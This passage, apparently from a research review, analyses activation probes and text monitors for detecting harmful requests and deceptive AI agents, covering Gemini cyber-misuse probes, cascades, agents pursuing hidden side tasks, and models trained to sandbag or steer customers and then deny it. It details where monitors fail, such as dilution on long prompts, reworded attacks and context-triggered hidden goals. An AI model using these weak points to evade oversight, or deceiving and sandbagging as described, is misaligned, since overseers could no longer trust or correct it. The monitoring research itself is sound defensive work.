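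The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. The position therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just said than on the model's previous position, which fits the rapid switches in the two-sided argument. Some of the apparent drift may also reflect subject matter, since a good reply to a distressed user sounds less like technical help.

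Drift predicted harm moderately well. The further a role prompt moved the model from the assistant end in one turn, the more often the model gave a harmful answer to an unrelated request in the next, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant end, and the demon gave more harmful answers, so an alarm based only on distance could not distinguish them.

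To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the axis. Whenever an activation fell below it, they added just enough of the axis direction to bring it back to the minimum. On prompts that use a persona to extract harmful answers, this "activation capping" cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four ability tests. They chose the layers and the minimum using those same prompts and tests, so the benefit on new ones may be smaller.

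### Harmfulness over several turns

Factuality probes can become less reliable as a conversation goes on, but harmful intent can become easier to detect. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) compared harmful and harmless conversations in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Its harmfulness directions generally separated the two kinds of conversation better in later turns than in early ones.

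This may be partly because users state their aim more openly towards the end. The best directions also came from the final turns of such conversations, so late turns resembled the training data most closely. Directions built from single prompts were less consistent across layers, so probes trained only on short requests may be less reliable.

Husieva and Alvarez also found that directions for harmfulness were only weakly aligned with those that separated successful attacks from failed ones, so a probe can recognise a harmful conversation without predicting whether the model will comply. Separation was usually best when the model had read the whole conversation, and worse when it read only the latest message or the same text packed into a single user message. A monitor that checks each message in isolation would lose some of the signal it could keep by reusing activations from the live conversation.

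## Google DeepMind's tests on long, multi-turn and adversarial prompts

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes on very long prompts, conversations that gradually turn harmful, and requests worded to avoid detection, all of which a deployed monitor has to handle. Google used the findings when it added misuse probes to Gemini.

The probes use activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with a cyber attack. These requests are hard to detect because they resemble the work of people who defend computer systems, which in turn resembles ordinary programming. The probes read only the user's side of the exchange, so the results don't cover harm that first appears in the model's answer.

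### What the probes saw in training

The training set was small, with 3,175 prompts, of which only 41 were multi-turn attacks. Four of the nine sets of test prompts had no counterpart in training.

| Test set | Contents | Similar prompts in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Harmless coding requests | Yes, but from a different Google service |
| Short security questions | Harmless questions that look like attacks, for example about past data breaches | Yes |
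| Security conversations | Multi-turn conversations that never become harmful | Yes |
| Long harmless prompts | Coding requests with whole code repositories attached, more than 900,000 tokens on average | No |
| Short attacks | Harmful requests of under 10,000 tokens, with labels from security experts | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | Synthetic conversations whose harmful aim emerges gradually | Yes, but few |
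| Long attacks | Short harmful requests next to, or in the middle of, large amounts of code | No |
| Known jailbreaks | Short attacks after changes meant to get round safety measures, using public methods | No |
| Reworded attacks | Short attacks in new wording by Gemini 2.5 Pro | No |

Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on separate validation data, which they also used to set the threshold. It isn't clear whether the validation data included long prompts. The main description of the datasets lists none, but an appendix lists 202 harmless and 429 harmful ones. If those prompts helped to set the threshold, the test was easier than it would have been with a threshold set without long prompts.

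### A measure that punishes false alarms

To compare designs on a single number, Kramár and colleagues averaged the error rates on all the test sets, with different weights:

weighted error = sum of (weight × error rate) / sum of weights

The error rate is the false positive rate for harmless sets and the share of missed attacks for harmful ones. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. One extra false alarm per hundred ordinary prompts therefore counts as much as ten extra misses per hundred attacks in one of the harmful sets. The weights reflect how rare attacks are in real traffic.

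Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many. For the design they eventually selected, the higher weight reduced the share of multi-turn attacks missed from 39% to 26%, and of reworded attacks missed from 70% to 42%, but it raised the false positive rate on ordinary short prompts from 0.2% to 0.7%. The miss rates that follow all use the weight of 5, so they depend on that choice as well as on the quality of the probes.

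### Five ways to combine token scores

The designs differ mainly in aggregation, the rule that turns the activations x₁ to xₙ of a prompt with n tokens into one score. The simplest design is a linear probe that takes the mean:

score = (w · x₁ + … + w · xₙ) / n

A second design uses the same trained weights but keeps a moving average, in which each new token counts for half, and takes its highest value:

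Eⱼ = 0.5 (w · xⱼ) + 0.5 Eⱼ₋₁, starting from E₀ = 0

score = the largest Eⱼ

The other three designs first pass each activation through a small neural network, which turns xⱼ into a new vector yⱼ. An attention probe then learns one vector, q, that sets how much weight each token gets, and another, v, that sets what the token contributes:

score = Σ exp(q · yⱼ) (v · yⱼ) / Σ exp(q · yⱼ)

Both sums run over all tokens. Each pair of q and v is called a head, and a probe with several heads adds up their results. Attention probes are not always better than simpler ones. In tests by EleutherAI, a research group, probes with eight heads mostly beat probes that use the mean on one collection of datasets, but probes with one head had mixed results. On a second collection, attention probes were not clearly better than probes that read only the last token.

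MultiMax, a new design from Kramár and colleagues, drops the weights and takes the highest contribution for each head:

score = sum over heads of the largest v · yⱼ

Their other new design, the rolling attention probe, applies the attention formula to each run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest result. For a single head:

r(t) = attention score over tokens t − 9 to t

score = the largest r(t)

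McKenzie and colleagues had earlier used the maximum of plain rolling averages. All five designs can run as the text comes in, without revisiting earlier tokens. Even the attention probe needs to store only two running numbers per head.

### Prompts of nearly a million tokens

The results on long prompts vary enormously, although the designs perform similarly on short attacks.

| Design | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
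|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0% |
| Moving average with maximum | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax, default number of heads | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0% | 82.1% |
| Rolling attention probe (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Dilution makes the mean linear probe useless on long prompts. An attention probe can give harmful tokens more weight, but it must still divide its total weight among all the tokens in the prompt. If each of 50 harmful tokens got 148 times the weight of an ordinary token, together they would have 89% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.8% in one of 900,000.

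In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts and missed most of the attacks, even though they write that attention probes raise too many false alarms on long prompts.

Taking a maximum prevents dilution but causes more false alarms. The 20-head version of MultiMax caught every long attack, but it also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts, which would make it unusable. The default version flagged only 7.8%. Part of this difference may be due to chance, because designs that use MultiMax scoring varied widely between random starting points.

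The rolling attention probe largely avoids both problems, and Kramár and colleagues chose it for their further experiments. When they repeatedly resampled their training runs, it beat both linear designs every time and the ordinary attention probe more than 99.6% of the time.

The 3.0% miss rate is less precise than it looks because it appears to come from only 231 long attacks, although an appendix lists 1,718 in the test set. Almost all the published miss rates correspond to whole numbers out of 231, and 3.0% would be 7 misses. The researchers removed many long attacks that overlapped with the training data, which may explain the smaller number. With 231 prompts, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 6%.

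Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, so the probe was flexible enough to handle them. But it cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts, because the activations for up to a million tokens don't fit in the training chips' memory. A developer training one probe might accept that, but it would be a serious obstacle to trying thousands of designs.

Kramár and colleagues tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. The best designs took maxima over tokens, much like MultiMax. The final one missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of harmless long prompts, and its overall error was statistically indistinguishable from that of the rolling attention probe. Because this search used long prompts to score the candidates, its result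 is weaker evidence that a design can cope with long prompts it was never adapted to.

Tests on familiar data would not have shown which design to choose. On 12 public datasets where training and test prompts came from the same source, the ordinary attention probe, which missed 88% of long attacks, had a median AUROC of 0.983, slightly above the rolling version's 0.979.

### How realistic the long prompts are

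The long attacks are partly synthetic, since each combines a short harmful request with a large amount of unrelated code. They test dilution well, but they favor a probe that scores a prompt by its worst ten tokens. In a real document, the harmful purpose might be spread over many passages that each look innocent.

The harmless long prompts are also all about code, so a developer would need to measure separately how often the probe would flag a long court judgment or a crime novel.

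*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026), a study of requests about chemical and biological weapons, gives some reason for concern about false alarms. The researchers found that probes which take the maximum token score, or something close to it, often rely on a few high-scoring tokens and flag harmless text that contains technical terms. They therefore trained a probe on the average of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows and added a penalty for uneven scores on harmless conversations.

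The method raised recall by 35.55% relative to strong existing probes at a false positive rate of 1%. The rolling attention probe was among the designs He and colleagues used for comparison. However, neighbouring windows share most of their tokens, so one token with a very high score can still raise the scores of all eight windows. The weapons conversations averaged about 3,000 tokens, so it is unclear how the method would perform on prompts hundreds of times longer.

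Small changes spread through a prompt can also weaken these designs. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tests probes on text with ordinary typos. Combining several token positions cut the loss from typos in one place to at most 0.5 percentage points, but probes that used attention or a maximum still lost about 3.8 points when the typos were spread out.

### Multi-turn and adversarial prompts

Kramár and colleagues also asked three Gemini models to judge whether each prompt was harmful. Comparing the probes with these text monitors shows whether a set of prompts is hard to classify in general or only hard for probes.

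| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Reworded attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 1.1% | 8.2% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Rolling attention probe (selected) | 0.7% | 11.5% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 14.8% | 27.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 19.7% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
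| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 13.1% | 20.9% | 10.6% | 33.9% |

The selected probe missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks. One likely reason is that its training data included only 41 of them. Another is that each of its windows covers only ten tokens, so it can't combine evidence from different turns itself and has to rely on Gemini's activations to carry information forward. But the task is hard in general, since the Gemini monitors processed the whole conversation and still missed 14% to 27% of the attacks.

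The moving average with a maximum missed only 5.4% of multi-turn attacks, but it flagged 75% of the harmless security conversations. Because false positive rates differ between designs, their miss rates are not directly comparable.

The probe did best on known jailbreaks, missing 2.4% of them, fewer than any of the Gemini monitors. The mean linear probe missed 70.5%, so aggregation matters a great deal here too. Perhaps the original request often remains recognisable in some part of the prompt, and a maximum can pick up that signal when a mean would dilute it.

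*Before the Last Token* (2026) reports a similar failure in probes that read only the final token. The probes detected 96% to 100% of the direct requests in AdvBench and HarmBench. They also caught most requests from another collection, but missed a substantial share of those same requests when jailbreak text surrounded them. A lower threshold would have caught some of the missed requests, but it would also have caused more false alarms on harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

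Rewording the attacks hurt detection much more than known jailbreaks did. The selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed 8.6% of the original short attacks. After rewording, the probe missed 42.5% and Flash 20.7%. Kramár and colleagues had another model check that Gemini's answers to the reworded prompts were still harmful, so it is unlikely that most of the missed prompts had become harmless.

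Kramár and colleagues call this set "adaptive red teaming", but in the final version the attacking model made only one attempt at each request, so it could not learn from its failures. They had tried letting it learn over repeated attempts, and dropped this because it worked no better than the same number of independent first attempts. A determined attacker who learned which prompts the monitor blocks could do better.

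*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) finds a similar weakness when requests are reworded so that harmful ones look harmless and vice versa. Every activation monitor had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on the original kind of data. The models themselves refused about 32% of the harmful reworded requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. Latent Guard, a published activation monitor, caught only 23% of the harmful ones at the same 4.5% false positive rate.

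With 2,000 training examples per class, linear probes in that study had an AUROC only 0.015 higher than classifiers trained on text embeddings (numerical summaries of the text from a separate model). Using the model's own activations therefore did little to protect against misleading wording.

Whether a probe or a text classifier works better can depend on the attack. Fomin compared an activation probe with a production text classifier at similar false positive rates, 3.7% for the probe and 3.0% for the classifier. The probe detected 31 percentage points more jailbreaks than the classifier, but only 65% of plain harmful requests, compared with the classifier's 97%. In the Gemini results, the probe also did best on known jailbreaks, but the text monitors had no consistent lead on direct requests.

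### Does a probe beat a language model?

Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes, a rolling attention probe with MultiMax scoring at test time, "outperforms all LLMs". This claim is still in the latest version of the paper, but the results there contradict it.

| Monitor | Weighted error, missed attacks weighted 5 | Weighted error, missed attacks weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 1.32% |
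| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.94% |
| Rolling attention probe with MultiMax scoring | 2.50% | 0.95% |
| Rolling attention probe (selected) | 2.64% | 0.88% |

With the final weights, both Flash and Pro did better than either probe. With the original weights, the selected probe had a lower error than all the Gemini monitors, so the sentence may be left over from an earlier draft. The original weights favour the probes because they make false alarms relatively more important, and because Kramár and colleagues could adjust each probe's threshold to suit the weights, while each Gemini monitor gives a fixed yes or no.

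The published weighted errors also don't match what the formula gives for the separate error rates. If long harmless prompts count as ordinary traffic, the weighted error should be about 3.1% for Flash and 4.2% for the selected probe. Flash still has the lower error, so the recalculated figures don't support the claim either.

The results suggest that the best probes come close to Flash and Pro in overall error for far less money. Kramár and colleagues estimate that the selected probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run. The error bars are wide, and the small differences in overall error could easily change with a new set of prompts. The gap on reworded attacks is much larger, and an operator who expects such attacks should give it more weight than the overall error.

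### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

An operator can also use both kinds of monitor in a cascade, where the probe handles clear cases and a language model judges the rest. This requires two thresholds:

| Probe score | What happens |
|---|---|
| At or below the lower threshold | The cascade treats the prompt as harmless |
| Between the two thresholds | The language model decides |
| At or above the upper threshold | The cascade treats the prompt as harmful |

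To find good thresholds, Kramár and colleagues sort the prompts by probe score and start by sending all of them to the language model. They then work inward from both ends of the list, using the probe's classification instead, and each time choose the end where the switch adds less error per language-model call saved. The switch can also reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right about a prompt that the language model gets wrong.

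A cascade of the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Sending more prompts to Flash lowered the error up to a point, then raised it. At every level of spending, pairing the probe with Flash worked better than pairing it with the more expensive Pro.

The exact saving is uncertain. Kramár and colleagues give the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. If all prompts cost the same, those shares would put the cost at about one-twelfth or one-thirtieth, and neither matches one-fiftieth exactly. They also plotted the cascade's results by trying different thresholds on the test data, so the best point probably looks slightly better than it would on new prompts. Most of the error bars overlap.

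*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a similar system for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. A linear probe decides which exchanges go to a small language-model classifier, and the system then averages their scores, so each score can offset errors in the other. On about 7,000 attempts by human testers to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the combined system resisted more attacks than the small classifier alone and used 100 times less computation. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

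A cascade doesn't always improve accuracy. *CT0* (2026) combines a fast first-stage classifier with a slower language-model judge and tests them on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless requests with adversarial wording.

| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier, lower threshold | 95.5% | 16.2% |
| Cascade, with the judge used for about 34% of requests | 94.4% | 14.8% |
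| Judge alone, on 300 of the harmful requests | 96.7% | 14.8% |

The judge alone did slightly better than the cascade, which performed almost the same as the fast classifier with a lower threshold. The cascade's advantage over the judge was that it cost less to run. Combining two monitors improves accuracy only if the second correctly classifies enough of the cases where the first gives an uncertain score.

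A cascade also misses any attack that its probe confidently scores as harmless, because the prompt never reaches the language model. *Before the Last Token* points out this weakness in systems where a final-token probe has to fire before a second safety mechanism starts. A long prompt could get past a first-stage mean linear probe in the same way. Developers should therefore count the attacks that score below the lower threshold on each new format, as well as measuring the accuracy of the whole cascade.

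### Beyond one developer's cyber-attack probes

The tests cover one domain and one model, which is enough to show that good results on short prompts don't guarantee good results on long ones, but not to establish which design is best. Kramár and colleagues say that their error bars make it hard to recommend a single one. Work by He and colleagues also suggests that the best rule depends on the data. Their method was consistently better than the closest existing design on weapons conversations. On general high-stakes prompts, its advantage over that design was only 0.3 to 1.1 points, and it fell up to 1.4 points short of the strongest alternative. Both comparisons use a version of AUROC that emphasises low false positive rates.

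*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) later reported good results with a different probe design for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. Instead of taking a maximum, the probe updates a small memory at every token, so each score can reflect evidence from earlier messages. This could help detect attacks that build up over several turns, where Google's ten-token windows are at a disadvantage.

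Alfano and colleagues trained the Beam probe on more than a million labelled passages from long agent transcripts, so it is hard to tell how much of its success comes from the memory. Google, by contrast, trained its rolling attention probe only on short prompts and then tested it on long ones.

They also replayed attacks that an outside company had developed against Beam. The estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% when they counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the response. However, these attacks were adapted to Beam, not to the probe, and Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

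## Probes on the transcripts of AI agents

Reflection AI could train its Beam probe on labelled agent transcripts. A developer without such data has to train a probe on chats and hope it still works when the model calls tools, reads their output and continues for dozens of steps. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation FAR.AI ran a large test of this in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes mostly on artificial conversations, then used them to catch agents doing things their users had not asked for.

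### A training set of false statements

The training set, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, each with its own topic or type of interaction. Half of the transcripts end with a false statement that contradicts either clear evidence earlier in the text or a well-known fact. For example, the model may misreport what a tool returned. Since the label follows from the text, the researchers could use the same examples for every model they probed.

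About 76% of the transcripts come from existing datasets with a follow-up question added, such as "Did you answer accurately?" Both honest and deceptive first answers appear with true and false replies to the follow-up, so a probe can't predict the label just from whether the first answer was a lie or whether the reply was "Yes" or "No". Another 18% come from models that lied in games, under pressure, on instruction, or while continuing to play a disreputable assistant. The rest are special cases, including very long conversations.

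Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the data as largely artificial. Other models wrote nearly all of the transcripts, and only 5.5% of the transcripts contain any reasoning, so the probes' inputs changed a lot when the probes moved to live agents.

### Two answers to the same question

After each tool call, the researchers add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They then write the model's reply for it, once as "No." and once as "Yes.", and run the probe on both versions:

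contrast score = probe score after "No." − probe score after "Yes."

The probe gives high scores to false statements. If the agent has done something unrequested, "No." is false and "Yes." is true, so the contrast should be high. Here is the calculation with invented scores:

| Step | Score after "No." | Score after "Yes." | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Part of a hidden task | 0.7 | 0.2 | +0.5 |
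| Honest, in a format that raises every score by 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 |

A threshold of 0.3 on the "No." score alone would wrongly flag the last row. The contrast is unaffected because the offset cancels out. Unlike centring, it doesn't require the operator to know the average score for each format. But a format that makes only one of the two answers look false would still change the contrast.

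The question also makes the model bring information about its earlier actions forward to the tokens that the probe reads, much like the closing phrase that Ichmoukhamedov and Martens added after small talk. All four probe types read only this last exchange, at six layers between 30% and 90% of the model's depth:

| Probe | What it reads | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | One token | Averages a linear probe for each layer |
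| Neural-network ensemble | One token | Averages a small neural network for each layer |
| Covariance probe | Every token of the exchange | Compresses the activations from all six layers, then uses their average and how they vary together |
| Axial probe | Every token of the exchange | A small transformer that compares tokens with one another, then layers |

With some models, the follow-up question changes the transcript that the probe reads. The chat templates of Qwen3.5 and, by default, Nemotron-3 delete earlier reasoning when a new user message arrives, so an operator can't reuse the activations from the live run and has to process the shortened transcript as well.

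### Catching hidden side tasks

In the SHADE-Arena and BashArena benchmarks, an agent works on an ordinary task and, in some episodes, also has secret instructions to pursue a side task. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran 700 SHADE-Arena episodes with each of nine agents and about 3,140 BashArena episodes with each of three. A language model marked the first step that served the side task. That step and all later ones counted as positive, and all other steps as negative. These labels therefore test whether a monitor can tell that the side task has begun, not whether it can identify each harmful step.

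The best probe's AUROC was 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitors. These differences are small, but the gap between probes and text monitors is much larger at a strict threshold. The table compares the covariance probe with two text monitors on the same BashArena steps, with recall measured at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Agent | Probe: AUROC | Probe: recall | Claude Haiku 5.5: AUROC | Claude Haiku 5.5: recall | Agent judging itself: AUROC | Agent judging itself: recall |
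|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.980 | 73% | 0.976 | 35% | 0.957 | 42% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.972 | 66% | 0.967 | 51% | 0.866 | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.991 | 92% | 0.967 | 48% | 0.978 | 76% |

Part of the gap arises because the text monitors rate each step from 0 to 100 and give many steps the same score. Nemotron-3 Ultra gave the maximum score to 1.03% of its own negative steps, so no threshold could both raise an alarm and stay within the 1% limit. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models also refused to judge some steps, or the provider blocked the request. The researchers gave these steps the highest suspicion score.

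The probes may also have had more information than the text monitors, which saw neither the agent's reasoning nor its system prompt. That prompt contained the side task, and the agent's activations could reflect it. A probe that detected only the prompt wouldn't score well, because steps before the side task began counted as negative, but a real agent might misbehave without any such instruction. Kimi K3's template also keeps earlier reasoning, so the 92% recall for that model isn't a fair comparison with monitors that can't read the reasoning. The result for Qwen3.5 is more convincing because its template removes earlier reasoning.

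Hollinsworth and colleagues' own figures don't fully support their conclusion that the probes "outperformed every action-only text monitor". On SHADE-Arena, at a false positive rate of about 5%, Haiku 5.5 caught 88.9% of Nemotron-3 Ultra's positive steps and GPT-6.1 Sol caught 84.8%, while the best probe caught 78.9%. On Kimi K3, Sol caught 92.0% and the best probe caught 89.2%. The advantage of probes is clearest at very low false positive rates and in cost.

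Even a 1% false positive rate is high for an agent, because it applies to every step. Qwen3.5 397B's honest BashArena episodes averaged 78 steps. If false alarms were independent, 54% of these episodes would contain at least one. They probably cluster, which would lower the figure. The researchers also set the thresholds on the test episodes, so a developer who sets a threshold in advance should expect a different rate.

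### More data, larger models and the chat template

Increasing the training data from 39,000 to about 153,000 transcripts raised AUROC on SHADE-Arena in all 12 combinations of probe type and agent that the researchers tested, and nine of the gains were statistically clear. The gains ranged from 0.003 to 0.010 for Qwen3.5 397B. The largest gain was 0.175, for the neural-network ensemble on Kimi K3.

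Variety in the data had a modest effect. With 6,000 transcripts, using several families instead of one raised AUROC by up to 0.049. With 39,000, using 28 families instead of 14 changed it by at most 0.005. This is compatible with studies of harmful requests, where varied data improved transfer, because even a single FIBS family can contain matched true and false replies.

Model size made a larger difference, as the SHADE-Arena results show. For each agent, the table gives the probe with the highest recall at a 1% false positive rate.

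| Agent | Best probe | Recall at 1% false positives | The same probe's recall at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | Covariance | 14.0% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Covariance | 74.7% | 91.9% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | Axial | 75.2% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Covariance | 73.0% | 93.6% |
| Nemotron-3 Nano, 30B | Neural-network ensemble | 23.2% | 39.5% |
| Nemotron-3 Super, 120B | Axial | 38.6% | 69.4% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra, 550B | Linear ensemble | 45.6% | 78.9% |
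| Kimi K3 | Covariance | 64.5% | 89.2% |

For Qwen3.5, recall at the strict threshold stopped improving beyond the 27B model. The smallest model completed none of the main tasks and may often not have understood what it had done, so its poor result may be due as much to the model as to the probe.

No probe was best in every case. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the covariance probe detected 29.1% of positive steps at the strict threshold, well below the simple linear ensemble, but the linear ensemble detected only 16.4% on Kimi K3. Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend one of the two probes that read every token, but a developer would still need to test several probes on the model they plan to monitor.

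Probes on small models were also sensitive to format. When the researchers changed one template setting to keep Nemotron-3's earlier reasoning in the transcript, AUROC on the Nano model fell by 0.13 to 0.17, to between 0.47 and 0.60, which is close to chance (0.5). It fell by 0.03 to 0.08 on Super and changed by less than 0.02 on Ultra. The training data lacked reasoning, which may explain why probes on small models did so badly.

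The wording of the follow-up question had a similar effect. On SHADE-Arena, rewording it changed AUROC by up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5 2B, but by at most 0.06 on Qwen3.5 models of 9B or larger. Larger agents still had trouble with vague questions in BashArena's long episodes. Asking whether the agent had done anything the user had not requested caused too many false alarms, so the researchers asked about "a hidden side task" instead. This raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07 on Qwen3.5 397B and Nemotron-3 Ultra, and by up to 0.12 on Kimi K3.

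The vague question is hard to answer after a long session, because an honest agent often has to change settings or fix problems that the user never mentioned, and some of these changes look like the side tasks. The specific question avoids this difficulty, but it describes the kind of misbehaviour that the researchers had planted. An operator who doesn't know what misbehaviour to expect can't be sure of choosing an equally good question.

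### When the transcript doesn't reveal the lie

A text monitor can't detect a false statement if the evidence against it exists only inside the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues built one test of this from multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way in ten out of ten tries. They then gave the model a hint that changed its answer, and asked whether it would have given the new answer without the hint.

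They also tested whether a threshold set to flag 5% of honest FIBS examples could carry over unchanged. On Qwen3.5 models of 9B and larger, the two larger Nemotron-3 models and Kimi K3, the axial probe caught 53% to 97% of the lies and flagged 0% to 7% of the honest replies. On the smallest Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 models, the axial and covariance probes flagged between 20% and 97% of the honest replies.

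A second test used questions on which Chinese models often repeat their government's position. With the threshold again fixed on FIBS, the axial probe and the neural-network ensemble caught 86% to 100% of the deceptive answers from Qwen3.5 models of 9B and above, and their false positive rates were at most 4%. This is some of the best evidence that a threshold can still work in a new setting, although the test excluded every answer that its judge rated ambiguous. Both tests used single questions, not long agent episodes.

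### Two studies of the same hidden goals

Four months earlier, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, had reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. The researchers trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it when asked. One assumed that the user was a woman, for example, and another deliberately did badly on maths questions in English. To check that the denials were lies, they kept only those in which the model's private reasoning acknowledged the behaviour.

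They tested four lie detectors, first on models they had told to lie and then on the specially trained ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers left unflagged, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, hidden behaviours | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, hidden behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
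| Earlier deception probe from Apollo Research | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| New probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The fourth detector, a language model that reads the private reasoning, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the hidden behaviours, partly because only lies visible in the reasoning were selected. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to work better on prompted lies when the model was more capable.

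The Apollo probe's AUROC of 0.75 is modest but well above chance, while its balanced accuracy is almost at chance. Much of the failure therefore came from the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues set to flag 1% of ordinary answers from another dataset. They also found an error in the code that set the threshold in the probe's original study. Correcting it reduced the published recall from at least 96% to 73.2% at a 1% false positive rate.

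Training the model seems to have caused most of the new probe's drop in accuracy. When the researchers instead used a system prompt to produce the behaviour about the user's gender, the new probe's balanced accuracy was 0.85. The Apollo probe was near chance even on this prompted version, so it failed to detect this kind of lie.

Cooney and colleagues suggested reading more than one layer and training on more varied examples. The FIBS probes use both changes, and Hollinsworth and colleagues tested them on seven of the same models. The table gives AUROC, and the ranges in the last column cover four layers.

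| Hidden behaviour | "Did you lie?" probe | Axial probe | Single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four behaviours, including invented citations | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.72–0.80 |
| Assumptions about the user's gender | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.81–0.92 |
| Deliberately poor maths | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.60–0.79 |
| Median | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.74–0.86 |

The more complex probe accounts for a large part of the improvement. At the best layer, a linear probe trained on FIBS had a median AUROC of 0.86, so the new training data and all the other differences between the studies can explain at most 0.11 of the improvement. At the worst of the four layers, the linear probe was no better than the older one. A developer would have to choose the layer without seeing these results.

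The comparison also let the axial probe read the model's private reasoning, where the goal appears in plain words. With the reasoning removed and a follow-up question added, the probe's median AUROC was 0.91 across eight models, one of them new. Comparing the probabilities the model gave to the possible replies also produced a median of 0.91. The probe therefore added little to asking the model a question and checking how confident it was in its answer.

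At a 2% false positive rate, the axial probe's median recall was 40%, ranging from 5% for poor maths to 94% for the new model. That median corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 0.69, not far above the 0.65 in the earlier study, although the two teams set their thresholds differently. The new probes rank lies much better, but they are too weak to establish that a model has no hidden goal. Cooney and colleagues had argued that a safety case would need that certainty.

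### A goal that depends on the customer

The eighth model has a goal that depends on whether one line of its system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer or a free-tier user. With enterprise customers, the model steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional cloud provider, and denies doing so when asked. With free-tier users, it behaves as it did before the extra training. In tests, it recommended the provider in 158 of 159 replies to enterprise customers and in none of 159 replies to free-tier users.

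The axial probe separated the denials to enterprise users from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.997, and caught 94% of them at a 2% false positive rate. For the same denials to free users, the AUROC was 0.745 and the probe flagged only 2% of them.

Hollinsworth and colleagues don't count the unflagged denials as errors. They had trained the model to stay close to its original behaviour with free users, so in that setting it has no goal to hide and its denial may be true. They describe the two tiers as activating different personas, each with its own beliefs. This fits Gemma's truth scores, which changed with the role it was playing. Their own model never promoted the provider to free users, which also supports the explanation.

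The explanation doesn't help an auditor much. Someone who tested only the free tier would get a truthful denial and a reassuring probe score, while the model went on misleading enterprise customers. The probe's score applies only to the current context, so the auditor has to find the context that activates the goal. The researchers acknowledge that this currently limits the use of probes in testing models before release.

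Researchers also risk explaining away real failures of a probe. The probes did worst on the model that deliberately gets maths wrong, with an AUROC of 0.63, and the researchers suggest that this model may not fully believe it has this goal when asked. As evidence, they report that AUROC rose to 0.93 when they put a maths question and the model's own answer before the denial. A second method that reads activations also did worst on this model.

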